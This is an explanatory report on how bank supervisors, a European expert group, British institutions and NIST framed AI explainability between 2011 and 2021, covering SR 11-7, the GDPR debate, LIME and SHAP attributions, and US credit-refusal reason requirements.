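# How regulators and standards bodies turned AI explainability into checklists, 2011 to 2021

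## What were these documents, and what is a feature attribution?

In machine learning, explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a model gave a particular output or how it works in general. It became a separate subject as organisations adopted models that nobody can read directly. For example, a bank can print a scorecard of ten weighted questions and debate each weight, but it cannot usefully do the same with a thousand decision trees that vote together, even if the trees are better at identifying bad borrowers.

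Between 2011 and 2021, two American bank supervisors, a European expert group, a pair of British institutions and the US standards institute published documents setting out what an organisation should be able to show when asked to explain a model. Over the same years, researchers built software that gives each of a model's inputs a number, called a feature attribution, for its share in the output. It is an open question whether the official documents or the people who used them narrowed explanation to these scores.

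### The four documents

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise US banks, issued the oldest of these documents, known as SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. SR 11-7 is the number of the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance itself is in the attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies were writing about models banks already used, for tasks such as underwriting credit, valuing positions and calculating how much capital to hold. But they defined a model broadly, as more or less any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, so the definition covers neural networks as well as regressions.

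Eight years later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued guidelines specifically for AI. The Commission had set up the group, which was an independent body according to Ó Fathaigh (2019), *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. On 8 April 2019 the group presented the guidelines, which had seven requirements, including transparency, along with a trial version of an assessment list. Organisations tested the list until 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020.

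The British guidance began as industrial policy. In their October 2017 review of the UK's AI industry, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended that two institutions develop a framework for explaining AI decisions: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The government gave them the job in April 2018. They published the guidance in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*). A later edition, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2022), appeared in October 2022.

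The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, released a draft of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* for comment in August 2020 and the final report in September 2021 (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The report proposed principles for any AI system that is intended or required to be explainable, whether or not it uses machine learning.

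| Document | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal force | AI in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Federal Reserve and OCC | April 2011 | Banks that the two agencies supervise | Supervisory guidance | Quantitative models of all kinds |
| Ethics guidelines and ALTAI | Expert group set up by the European Commission | April 2019 and July 2020 | Developers and deployers of AI | None; voluntary self-assessment | AI systems in general |
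| *Explaining decisions made with AI* | ICO and The Alan Turing Institute | May 2020 | Organisations that use AI in decisions about people | Good-practice guidance, not a statutory code | Mainly supervised learning on personal data |
| *Four Principles* | NIST, in a report by Phillips and colleagues | Draft August 2020, final September 2021 | Researchers, developers and policy makers | None; a research report | All AI techniques |

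No legislature passed any of these documents, but some were harder to ignore than others. SR 11-7 came from the agencies that examine the banks, which wrote that all banks should make their internal policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". The ICO can fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, and its guidance explains how it interprets that law, but it cannot fine anyone just for departing from the guidance. The European guidelines and the NIST report had no enforcer.

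The US agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for failing to comply, and the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The British guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the UK's limits on automated decisions, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Automated Decision-Making*.

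### Why regulators wanted explanations

The bank supervisors were worried about losses. A model can contain an error, or a bank can use a sound model on a product or in a market it was not built for. The supervisors use the term "model risk" for the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Someone who does not know what a model assumes cannot tell when those assumptions have stopped holding. The supervisors therefore wanted informed people other than the builders to criticise each model, and these critics need information about the model to do so.

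The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute were concerned with the person affected by a decision. When a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant knows whom to ask for the reason. That is less clear when an AI system is involved, and the two bodies wanted to preserve accountability. They said people could use the reasons behind a decision to challenge it if they thought the reasoning was flawed, or to work out what to change for a better outcome next time if they thought it was sound. They also saw a benefit for organisations that use AI, because staff have to understand a model before they can explain it to customers.

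In August 2020, NIST used a loan application to illustrate its draft. The software designer wants an explanation to help improve the system, while the applicant wants to understand why she was refused or, if she was approved, how to keep her good credit rating. One explanation may not serve both. Jonathon Phillips, the report's lead author, said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

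Law was another motive. Phillips and colleagues cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation in Europe.

### The GDPR and the right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018. Its rules do not depend on the technology used. The provisions that matter for models are the handful on automated decisions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes at length in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

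Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation that makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must tell the people whose data it holds, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences. Article 13 imposes this duty when the organisation collected the data from the person, and Article 14 when it got the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information at any time.

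The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but in none of those articles. The recital says a person's safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not legally binding.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation, and researchers, journalists and government bodies took up the claim. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it would not. They distinguished a general account of how a system works, which an organisation can give before any decision, from the reasons for a specific decision, such as how features were weighted in a person's case. They read Articles 13 to 15 as securing only the general account, which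 they called a "right to be informed". Reasons for a specific decision appear only in a non-binding recital, and because an earlier draft of the law had included them, their absence from the binding text looked deliberate. Even if the recital were binding, they argued, it would cover only decisions with serious effects and no human involved. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute later took the recital to show that a right to an explanation after the decision is implicit in Articles 15 and 22. The disagreement matters in practice because a general description of a credit model can satisfy a right to be informed, but explaining one refusal requires something computed from that applicant's data.

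On 27 February 2025, well after all four documents were published, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer in Austria was entitled to an explanation of her automated credit score. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract of €10 a month because of the score, which came from the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but an Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the score had come about. The EU judges held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to see which of her data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

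### Interpretable models, black boxes and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a sparse regression (one with few terms). Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable because the model is its own explanation. For example, anyone can see why an applicant was refused by following her answers down the decision tree. A black box model is one whose workings people cannot follow directly, such as a neural network or a large ensemble of trees. The NIST text uses the term "closed-box" instead.

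Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Phillips and colleagues cite, disputes the usual argument for using black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. She maintains that in many cases an interpretable model is just as accurate, and that organisations should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no interpretable model can match their accuracy.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods require only the ability to submit inputs to the model and observe its outputs. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all cases. The coefficients of a logistic regression provide both, because they describe the model's behaviour in every case and, when multiplied by the input values for one case, explain that case's output.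 A black box has no such coefficients to read, so a post-hoc method has to construct a substitute.

Feature attribution is one of several kinds of post-hoc explanation. It assigns each input a share of the model's output, which the three other kinds described here do not. A counterfactual explanation is a similar case that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with a higher income. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes as one input changes. A third technique estimates how much each training example influenced a given decision.

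Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Phillips and colleagues call a similar property "explanation accuracy". An explanation can be faithful even when the model's decision is wrong. One way to measure fidelity is to score how well the explanation predicts the model's own outputs. For images, researchers have deleted the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measured how far the model's confidence falls.

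### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case, much as a winding road is nearly straight for a few metres.

1. Choose the case to explain, *x*, say one refused loan application.
2. Make many altered copies of it. For a loan application the software changes some of the values; for a photograph it divides the picture into patches and blacks some of them out.
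3. Run the black box *f* on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from *x*.
5. Fit a simple model *g*, typically linear with only a few terms, to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies cost more.
6. Report the coefficients of *g* as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME's explanation of *x* is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

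Here *G* is the set of simple models on offer, and $\pi_x$ is the weighting by distance. The term *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces *f* near *x*, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that *g* uses. Ribeiro and colleagues took *L* to be a weighted squared error:

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The symbol $z'$ describes each copy using a 1 for every part of the original that remains and a 0 for every part that is missing. A small *L* means high fidelity near the case and a small $\Omega$ means a readable explanation, but improving one often worsens the other. The user also has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, which determines how large a neighbourhood counts as near.

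### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, goes back to an older problem: how to divide what a team has earned together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved it in 1953. Let *N* be a set of *n* players and let *v(S)* be what a group *S* of them can earn on its own. Player *i* should receive

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

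The term in square brackets is what player *i* adds by joining the group *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

Lundberg and Lee treated the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff. For example, a model with two inputs, A and B, might output 10 with neither input, 14 with A alone, 12 with B alone and 20 with both.

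| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| B, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A gets 6 and B gets 4, which add up to the whole rise of 10. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that always shares out the full total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and adds each player's shares when two games are added together. Alone, A raises the output by 4 and B by 2. The remaining 4 points arise only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits them equally.

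LIME gives slightly different numbers for the same model. Suppose the case being explained has both inputs and gets a weight of 1, each copy that lacks one input gets ½, and the copy that lacks both gets ¼. The best-fitting linear model, with no penalty for complexity, then gives about 6.7 for A and 4.7 for B. These add up to more than the actual rise, and the linear model predicts about 19.6 for the case itself, where the real output is 20. Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods coincide for one particular choice of weights. In this example, those weights are equal for the two copies that lack one input and overwhelmingly larger for the case itself and the copy that lacks both. The regression then gives 6 for A and 4 for B.

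An exact calculation needs the output for every possible group of inputs. Twenty inputs make 1,048,576 groups, so in practice the software samples some of them or uses the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a tree. SHAP is therefore a family of methods. To rank inputs globally, analysts commonly average the size of the local attributions over many cases.

Every loan application lists an income, so to calculate a score "without income" the software has to substitute some other value. It takes that value from a baseline, the reference case or population against which the method measures each input's contribution. Suppose a credit score falls by 2 points for each missed payment and an applicant has missed three. Her missed payments get an attribution of −4 if the baseline applicant missed one payment and −6 if the baseline applicant missed none. Both figures are correct, but a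 reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison produced the figure.

SR 11-7 predates LIME by five years and SHAP by six. A few researchers had applied Shapley values to predictive models by 2011, but there was no standard package that a bank could run on a credit model. If an attribution satisfies an expectation in SR 11-7, the agencies must have written that expectation with other kinds of evidence in mind. The European expert group, the two British institutions and NIST all wrote after LIME and SHAP were public, and Phillips and colleagues name both as commonly used. By 2026 the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies were listing "interpretability measures" as a practical way to check the design of some models.

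## What did SR 11-7 ask banks to understand about their models?

SR 11-7 does not use the words "explainability" or "interpretability," and its 21-page attachment does not use "explainable" or "interpretable" either. The attachment uses "transparent" only in discussing records of whether staff followed the bank's own policies. Even so, in 2018 a Federal Reserve governor named SR 11-7 first among the existing rules and guidance relevant to AI in banking, and by August 2021 the OCC had included explainability in its instructions for examining banks' models. The 2011 text does set out many things that people inside the bank should understand about a model, most of them about the model as a whole.

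### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model broadly, as having three components. The input component supplies data and assumptions, the processing component turns them into estimates, and the reporting component translates the estimates into something the business can use. For a credit card lender, these might be the applicant's credit file, the scoring formula and the screen on which a loan officer sees the score. A method still counted as a model if its inputs were based partly or wholly on judgement, as long as it produced a number.

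SR 11-7 asked banks to check a model's inputs, processing and reports, so understanding the formula was not enough. It noted that modellers and decision makers often come from different backgrounds and may read the same report differently. It also said that reports can help by giving a range of estimates for different inputs and assumptions, because a single figure can look more precise than it is.

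SR 11-7 traced model risk to two sources, errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. Errors can enter at any point from the choice of sample to the computer code, including through the shortcuts that make a hard calculation manageable. A bank can misuse a model by accident if it keeps using the model unchanged after its customers start to behave differently. A reviewer has to examine the calculation to find errors. A manager can leave that work to others but has to know what circumstances the model assumes in order to avoid misusing it.

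The Federal Reserve and the OCC considered a model riskier if it was complex, had uncertain inputs, was widely used or informed high-stakes decisions. They set no limit on complexity, but a bank that used a model that was hard to follow had to put more work into controlling it. A small bank with a few simple models could do much less than a large one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017 but generally did not apply it to institutions with less than $1 billion in assets.

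### Effective challenge

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", the agencies' term for criticism by informed and objective people who can get the bank to act on what they find. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a product launching has little incentive to find fault with its model. A reviewer who cannot do the mathematics will miss the fault, and one with no standing in the bank may find it but be unable to get it fixed.

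The agencies therefore wanted reviewers who were independent of the model's developers and users, with explicit authority to challenge both. They suggested that a bank could show its reviewers had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of their work. They considered the developer an important but not objective source of information. They were also wary of relying on the business managers who use a model, since managers are less likely to question a result that favours them.

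The agencies seem to have wanted banks to explain a model in enough detail for a sceptical specialist to find its faults. A customer who is refused credit needs a different explanation, one that gives the reasons for the refusal, and separate credit laws required lenders to provide it.

### The three elements of validation

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected and suits its purpose. The agencies expected banks to validate a model before using it and to review it at least once a year afterwards. Validation had three core elements: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

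Reviewers evaluate conceptual soundness by judging the quality of the model's design and construction. They read the documentation and examine the evidence for the model's methods and choice of variables. They also check that the developers' judgement was careful and consistent with published research and industry practice.

Ongoing monitoring begins when staff start using the model. Reviewers check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the model with another model or data source, a check the agencies called benchmarking. They also study overrides, cases where staff set aside or change the model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

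Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a bank's model estimates a daily trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should have two or three larger losses. Ten would suggest the model understates the risk. Even three might be a bad sign if they all came in one week, and the agencies asked banks to look for such clusters.

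A black box can pass much of the monitoring and outcomes analysis without anyone looking inside it, because reviewers are comparing its outputs with something else. But when a forecast failed, the agencies expected the bank to work out whether the developers had left out an important factor, had made a wrong assumption (for example, that an effect follows a straight line), or had missed only by chance. That requires knowing what the model does with its inputs. Reviewers also need this knowledge before the model goes into use, to assess its conceptual soundness.

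### Passages later read as demands for explanation

The agencies wrote that developers should document a model's "design, theory, and logic" well and generally support them with published research and sound industry practice. Developers were also to explain the mathematics and any approximations in detail, with particular attention to merits and limitations. The developer of an ordinary credit scorecard can do this easily. She can write down why she expects missed payments to predict default, cite supporting research and defend the weight she gave them. With an ensemble of a thousand trees, she can describe the training procedure in just as much detail and cite research on how well it predicts, but no person chose the rules in the trees. The agencies did not address whether documenting the training procedure would count as documenting the model's logic.

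SR 11-7 also asked reviewers to assess the key assumptions and the choice of variables, "with analysis of their impact on model outputs". The impact is evidence for assessing the choice of variables, so feature attributions alone would not be enough, even though this passage reads more like a request for them than any other in SR 11-7. For example, if a postcode has a large effect on credit scores, an attribution can measure that effect accurately, but the reviewer still has to decide whether a postcode belongs in the model.

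The agencies recommended sensitivity analysis "where appropriate to the particular model". The reviewer makes a small change to an input or internal setting and checks that the output moves by about as much as expected. A large jump may mean the model is unstable. The test requires an expectation set in advance, which usually comes from the theory behind the model or from experience with similar ones.

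They added that varying several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose a model puts an applicant's probability of default at 5%. With a slightly lower income it gives 6%, and with a slightly higher card balance it also gives 6%. A reviewer who ran only these two tests would expect about 7% for both changes together, but the model gives 15%. Write *f* for the model, *a* and *b* for the original income and balance, and *a′* and *b′* for the altered ones. In percentage points, the interaction is

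$$f(a',b') - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a,b) = 15 - 6 - 6 + 5 = 8$$

The reviewer can find those 8 points only by changing both inputs together. A thorough search requires many tests, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The agencies did not specify which combinations to try. They also encouraged stress tests with extreme values to find where a model stops being reliable.

The agencies considered comparison with alternative theories and approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling, and they asked for it again at validation. A bank that compared a black box with a short scorecard would learn how much accuracy it gained from the extra complexity. The agencies did not tell banks to prefer the simpler model if the two performed equally well. Cynthia Rudin later argued for roughly that rule in high-stakes decisions.

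SR 11-7 comes closest to later ideas of explainability on its last page, where it says documentation should be detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how the model operates, its limitations and its assumptions. The agencies listed developers, users, control and compliance staff, and supervisors among those who would benefit, but not customers. They were asking for what is now called a global explanation, and the guidance never asks a bank to explain a particular output.

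SR 11-7 did address one kind of opaque model, those that banks bought from vendors. When a vendor would not show its code, the guidance said the bank "may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking". The vendor still had to provide evidence explaining the product's components, design and intended use. More generally, if a bank could not carry out a necessary check before using a model, it was to tell the users and senior management and offset the uncertainty with other controls. If a model's deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject it. Regulators found these passages on incomplete knowledge useful when machine learning arrived.

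### Lael Brainard's speeches

In her November 2018 speech *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?*, Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, counted "complex algorithms like AI" among the models that SR 11-7 covered. She was giving her own views, not necessarily those of the Board.

She did not think the guidance ruled out opaque models. Reviewers who could not fully evaluate a model might recommend that the bank use it more cautiously or with compensating controls, such as "circuit-breakers". She thought the opacity of AI was, to some degree, an extension of a problem that banks already had with vendors' proprietary models. The comparison is weak in one respect, as she partly acknowledged. A vendor can normally explain its own product, but perhaps nobody can easily explain some AI results, including the people who created the algorithm.

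Brainard expected the level of understanding banks needed to depend on how they used a model. To fight fraud, they might need tools as adaptable as the criminals' own, and she accepted that such tools would probably be somewhat opaque. She was more concerned about consumer lending, where lenders have to avoid discrimination and tell applicants why they refused them. For lending, she was hopeful about "explainable" AI tools, which researchers were developing partly to widen access to credit.

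By January 2021 she was more specific and more guarded about such tools. In *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services*, Brainard (2021) gave two reasons machine learning models tend to be opaque: an algorithm builds the model instead of a person, and the model can use complicated interactions that people would probably not have found. She separated interpretable models, whose developers can "look under the hood", from those that need a post-hoc method, which in effect makes a model of the model. Her notes cite the researchers who published LIME, as well as Rudin's case against explaining black boxes.

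Brainard warned that post-hoc explanations "may not always be accurate or reliable", because they are based on a model's behaviour rather than its underlying logic, but she thought they might be suitable in some contexts. One of the key questions for banks would be when a post-hoc explanation was acceptable and when they needed an interpretable model. She did not answer it, but she suggested what to consider. A bank might accept more opacity in a "challenger" model, which only prompts staff to ask further questions, than in one that triggers decisions automatically. An explanation that only someone with a doctorate in mathematics could follow might suit a developer but would be of little use to a compliance officer.

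She also thought explanations could give managers confidence that a model would not suddenly become erratic on unfamiliar data. But she cautioned that even an accurate explanation does not guarantee a reliable model, and that banks should be slow to rely on models that nobody has tested over time. In a note to the speech, she linked the subject to SR 11-7's phrase about design, theory and logic, and to its use of back-testing and benchmarking to establish that a model is sound.

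### The 2021 request for information

Two months later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) joined the three bank supervisors in asking the industry how it was using AI, in a public consultation that NCUA (2021) announced on 29 March. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The agencies applied the term to individual outcomes as well as to a system's overall functioning, which added the local explanations that SR 11-7 lacked.

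A footnote defines conceptual soundness broadly, to include the quality of the theory, design, methodology, data and testing, as well as confirmation that the approach suits its intended use. A bank could therefore know exactly how a model turns inputs into outputs and still doubt its conceptual soundness, for example because the training data came from a different sort of borrower.

The agencies thought explainability could help in judging a system's soundness. They wrote that managers without some insight into a system's general operating principles may be unable to evaluate with confidence how it will behave in unforeseen circumstances. A lack of explainability could also hinder independent review, audit and compliance with consumer protection law.

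The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC then described the techniques that researchers had developed in response, which are called "post-hoc" because they interpret "the outputs rather than the design". Under SR 11-7, evaluating conceptual soundness mainly meant evaluating the design. In Question 2, the agencies asked how institutions used post-hoc methods to help evaluate conceptual soundness, how common the methods were, and whether they had limitations. In Question 15, they asked how a lender using AI could identify its reasons for refusing credit. The agencies listed SR 11-7 among the guidance that might be relevant to AI, but they took no position on whether a post-hoc method could meet its expectations.

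### The OCC's handbook for examiners

In August 2021 the OCC published *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for its examiners. It reprints passages from the 2011 guidance in boxes, with the OCC's commentary between them, so readers can see where the OCC added explainability. Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers had to assess assumptions and variables, analyse their effect on outputs and look closely at any limitations. The OCC repeated this expectation and added the words "including model transparency and explainability for AI approaches".

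The OCC acknowledged that conceptual soundness may be hard to evaluate when a model's theory and logic are not transparent. It said the appropriate level of explainability depended on the model's use and the risk involved. For significant decisions, such as whether to grant credit, a bank should have a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions". This demands more than the corresponding passages of SR 11-7 in 2011, which called for reviewers to understand a model's design, assumptions and limitations but did not mention how it reached particular conclusions.

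The standard doesn't specify a technique. Examiners were to discuss how the bank explored "various approaches" to finding out whether its staff understood how models function and make decisions. They were also to discuss whether the bank had identified limitations and used compensating controls. A bank might answer with SHAP values or an interpretable model, and the examiner would have to judge the answer.

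Elsewhere in the booklet, the OCC uses "explainable" in a different sense. It wanted the documentation to make the developers' choices explainable, such as their sample, numerical routines and inputs. A bank can fully meet this expectation for a black box, because people made those choices and can give their reasons. The OCC also recognised that some AI might fall outside the definition of a model, for instance because its output is not a number. It expected the bank to manage the AI's risk proportionately whether or not it counted as a model.

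This OCC document is the closest of the American bank texts to a literal checklist. It contains step-by-step examination procedures, many with bulleted points to consider, and an internal control questionnaire of nearly 20 pages. But the OCC told examiners to choose the steps relevant to the bank and said they would seldom need all of them.

### The replacement of SR 11-7

The OCC withdrew this booklet and the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists them among four rescinded publications, the oldest of which was 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced them with a much shorter text, known as SR 26-2. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve said the change reflected fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, as well as significant advances in modelling.

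The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC now define "model" more narrowly, as a complex quantitative method. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, but a footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

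The treatment of conceptual soundness changed as well, along with the related expectations about testing and documentation.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory behind the model | Developers document it; published research and industry practice should generally support it | Evaluating it "may be important for some models" |
| Interpretability | Not mentioned | "Interpretability measures" may be more practical for other models |
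| Choice of variables | Reviewers assess it and analyse the effect on outputs | Not mentioned separately from other modelling choices |
| Sensitivity analysis | Recommended where appropriate, including changes to several inputs at once | Not mentioned |
| Benchmarking | Mainly part of ongoing monitoring | Another possible assessment of conceptual soundness |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates | "Adequate"; helps with continuity and with tracking problems |

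In 2011 the agencies expected reviewers to examine a model's theory as well as run other tests. In 2026 they presented the evaluation of theory as one of several possible assessments, and suggested that others may be more practical for some models. This is realistic for machine learning, since a large ensemble of trees contains no theory of why people default. An interpretability measure can indicate which relationships the model relies on, but somebody still has to decide whether there are good grounds for relying on them. The agencies left room for that decision, since they kept effective challenge and still expect critical analysis of the evidence from the model's development.

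Benchmarking checks a model's design even less directly. In 2011 the agencies warned that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". They left this warning out in 2026, although two models trained on the same flawed data can produce similar results and both be wrong.

The Federal Reserve and OCC did not define "interpretability measures" or give an example. Feature attributions seem to qualify, and partial dependence plots might too. This is the first wording in the agencies' main guidance on model risk that appears to invite such tools, and it came ten years after LIME. At least in American bank supervision, the agencies did not lead banks to use attribution by requesting it in this guidance first.

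SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still applies to other AI models, so it covers a machine learning model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot built on a large language model. The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for systems outside its scope through their own risk management. The OCC wrote in April 2026 that the agencies planned to issue another request for information soon, this time also covering generative and agentic AI.

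## How did US lenders turn a refusal into a ranked list of reasons?

SR 11-7 never required banks to explain particular outputs, but US banks already had to explain one kind, refusals of credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, has required creditors to give reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and was still responsible for them when it issued SR 11-7. The new CFPB took over that responsibility on 21 July 2011, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

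The duty to give reasons for a refusal was separate from SR 11-7 but applied to the same models. Lenders had to find a few accurate phrases to explain the decision to each person refused on the basis of a model.

### What the lender has to tell the applicant

A creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. The rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires the creditor to give the principal reasons and to be specific. Telling the applicant that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. That is the most obvious true answer when a scoring model makes the decision, so the creditor has to look for the reasons among the factors that make up the score.

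The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor cannot leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice has to say so, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

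However, the creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short, so an accurate notice can still tell the applicant very little. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

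Regulation B also includes sample forms with a checklist of reasons for the lender to select, such as "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "unable to verify income". A lender satisfies the duty to state reasons if it uses the main forms properly, according to the text of the regulation reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. It may also write its own forms.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires another list. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score has to disclose the score and up to four key factors, which the Act defines as the things that hurt that person's score, in order of importance. The lender may have to give a fifth if one of the factors is the number of inquiries, which are records of lenders looking at the person's credit file. The company that makes the score usually supplies the factors with it, as short standard phrases that the industry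 calls reason codes.

The lender cannot meet both duties by copying these factors into the notice, because the commentary says that disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. The lender may, for example, have refused the applicant because of her income, which is not part of an ordinary credit score.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) find two purposes in the legislative history for requiring the notices. Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. It also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records. A list of reasons can serve one purpose better than the other, which became clear once lenders used more complicated models.

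### Counting points below the average

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe how a traditional scorecard works. The builder cuts each factor into bands and gives each band a number called its weight of evidence:

$$\text{WoE}_b = \ln\frac{\text{share of defaulters in band } b}{\text{share of non-defaulters in band } b}$$

Suppose 30% of defaulters but only 10% of other borrowers use more than 80% of their card limits. That band's weight of evidence is ln 3, or about 1.1. A regression then gives each factor a coefficient, which is multiplied by the band's weight to get its contribution to the score. An applicant using 85% of her limit gets the same contribution from that factor whether she has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments.

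Since every factor has its own points, finding the reasons for a refusal is a matter of subtraction. The commentary gives two acceptable methods. The lender can take the applicant's points on each factor and see where they fall furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. In symbols, the contribution of factor *j* is

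$$c_j = s_j(x_j) - \bar{s}_j$$

where $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points the applicant gets for factor *j* and $\bar{s}_j$ is the comparison group's average. The lender names the factors with the most negative contributions.

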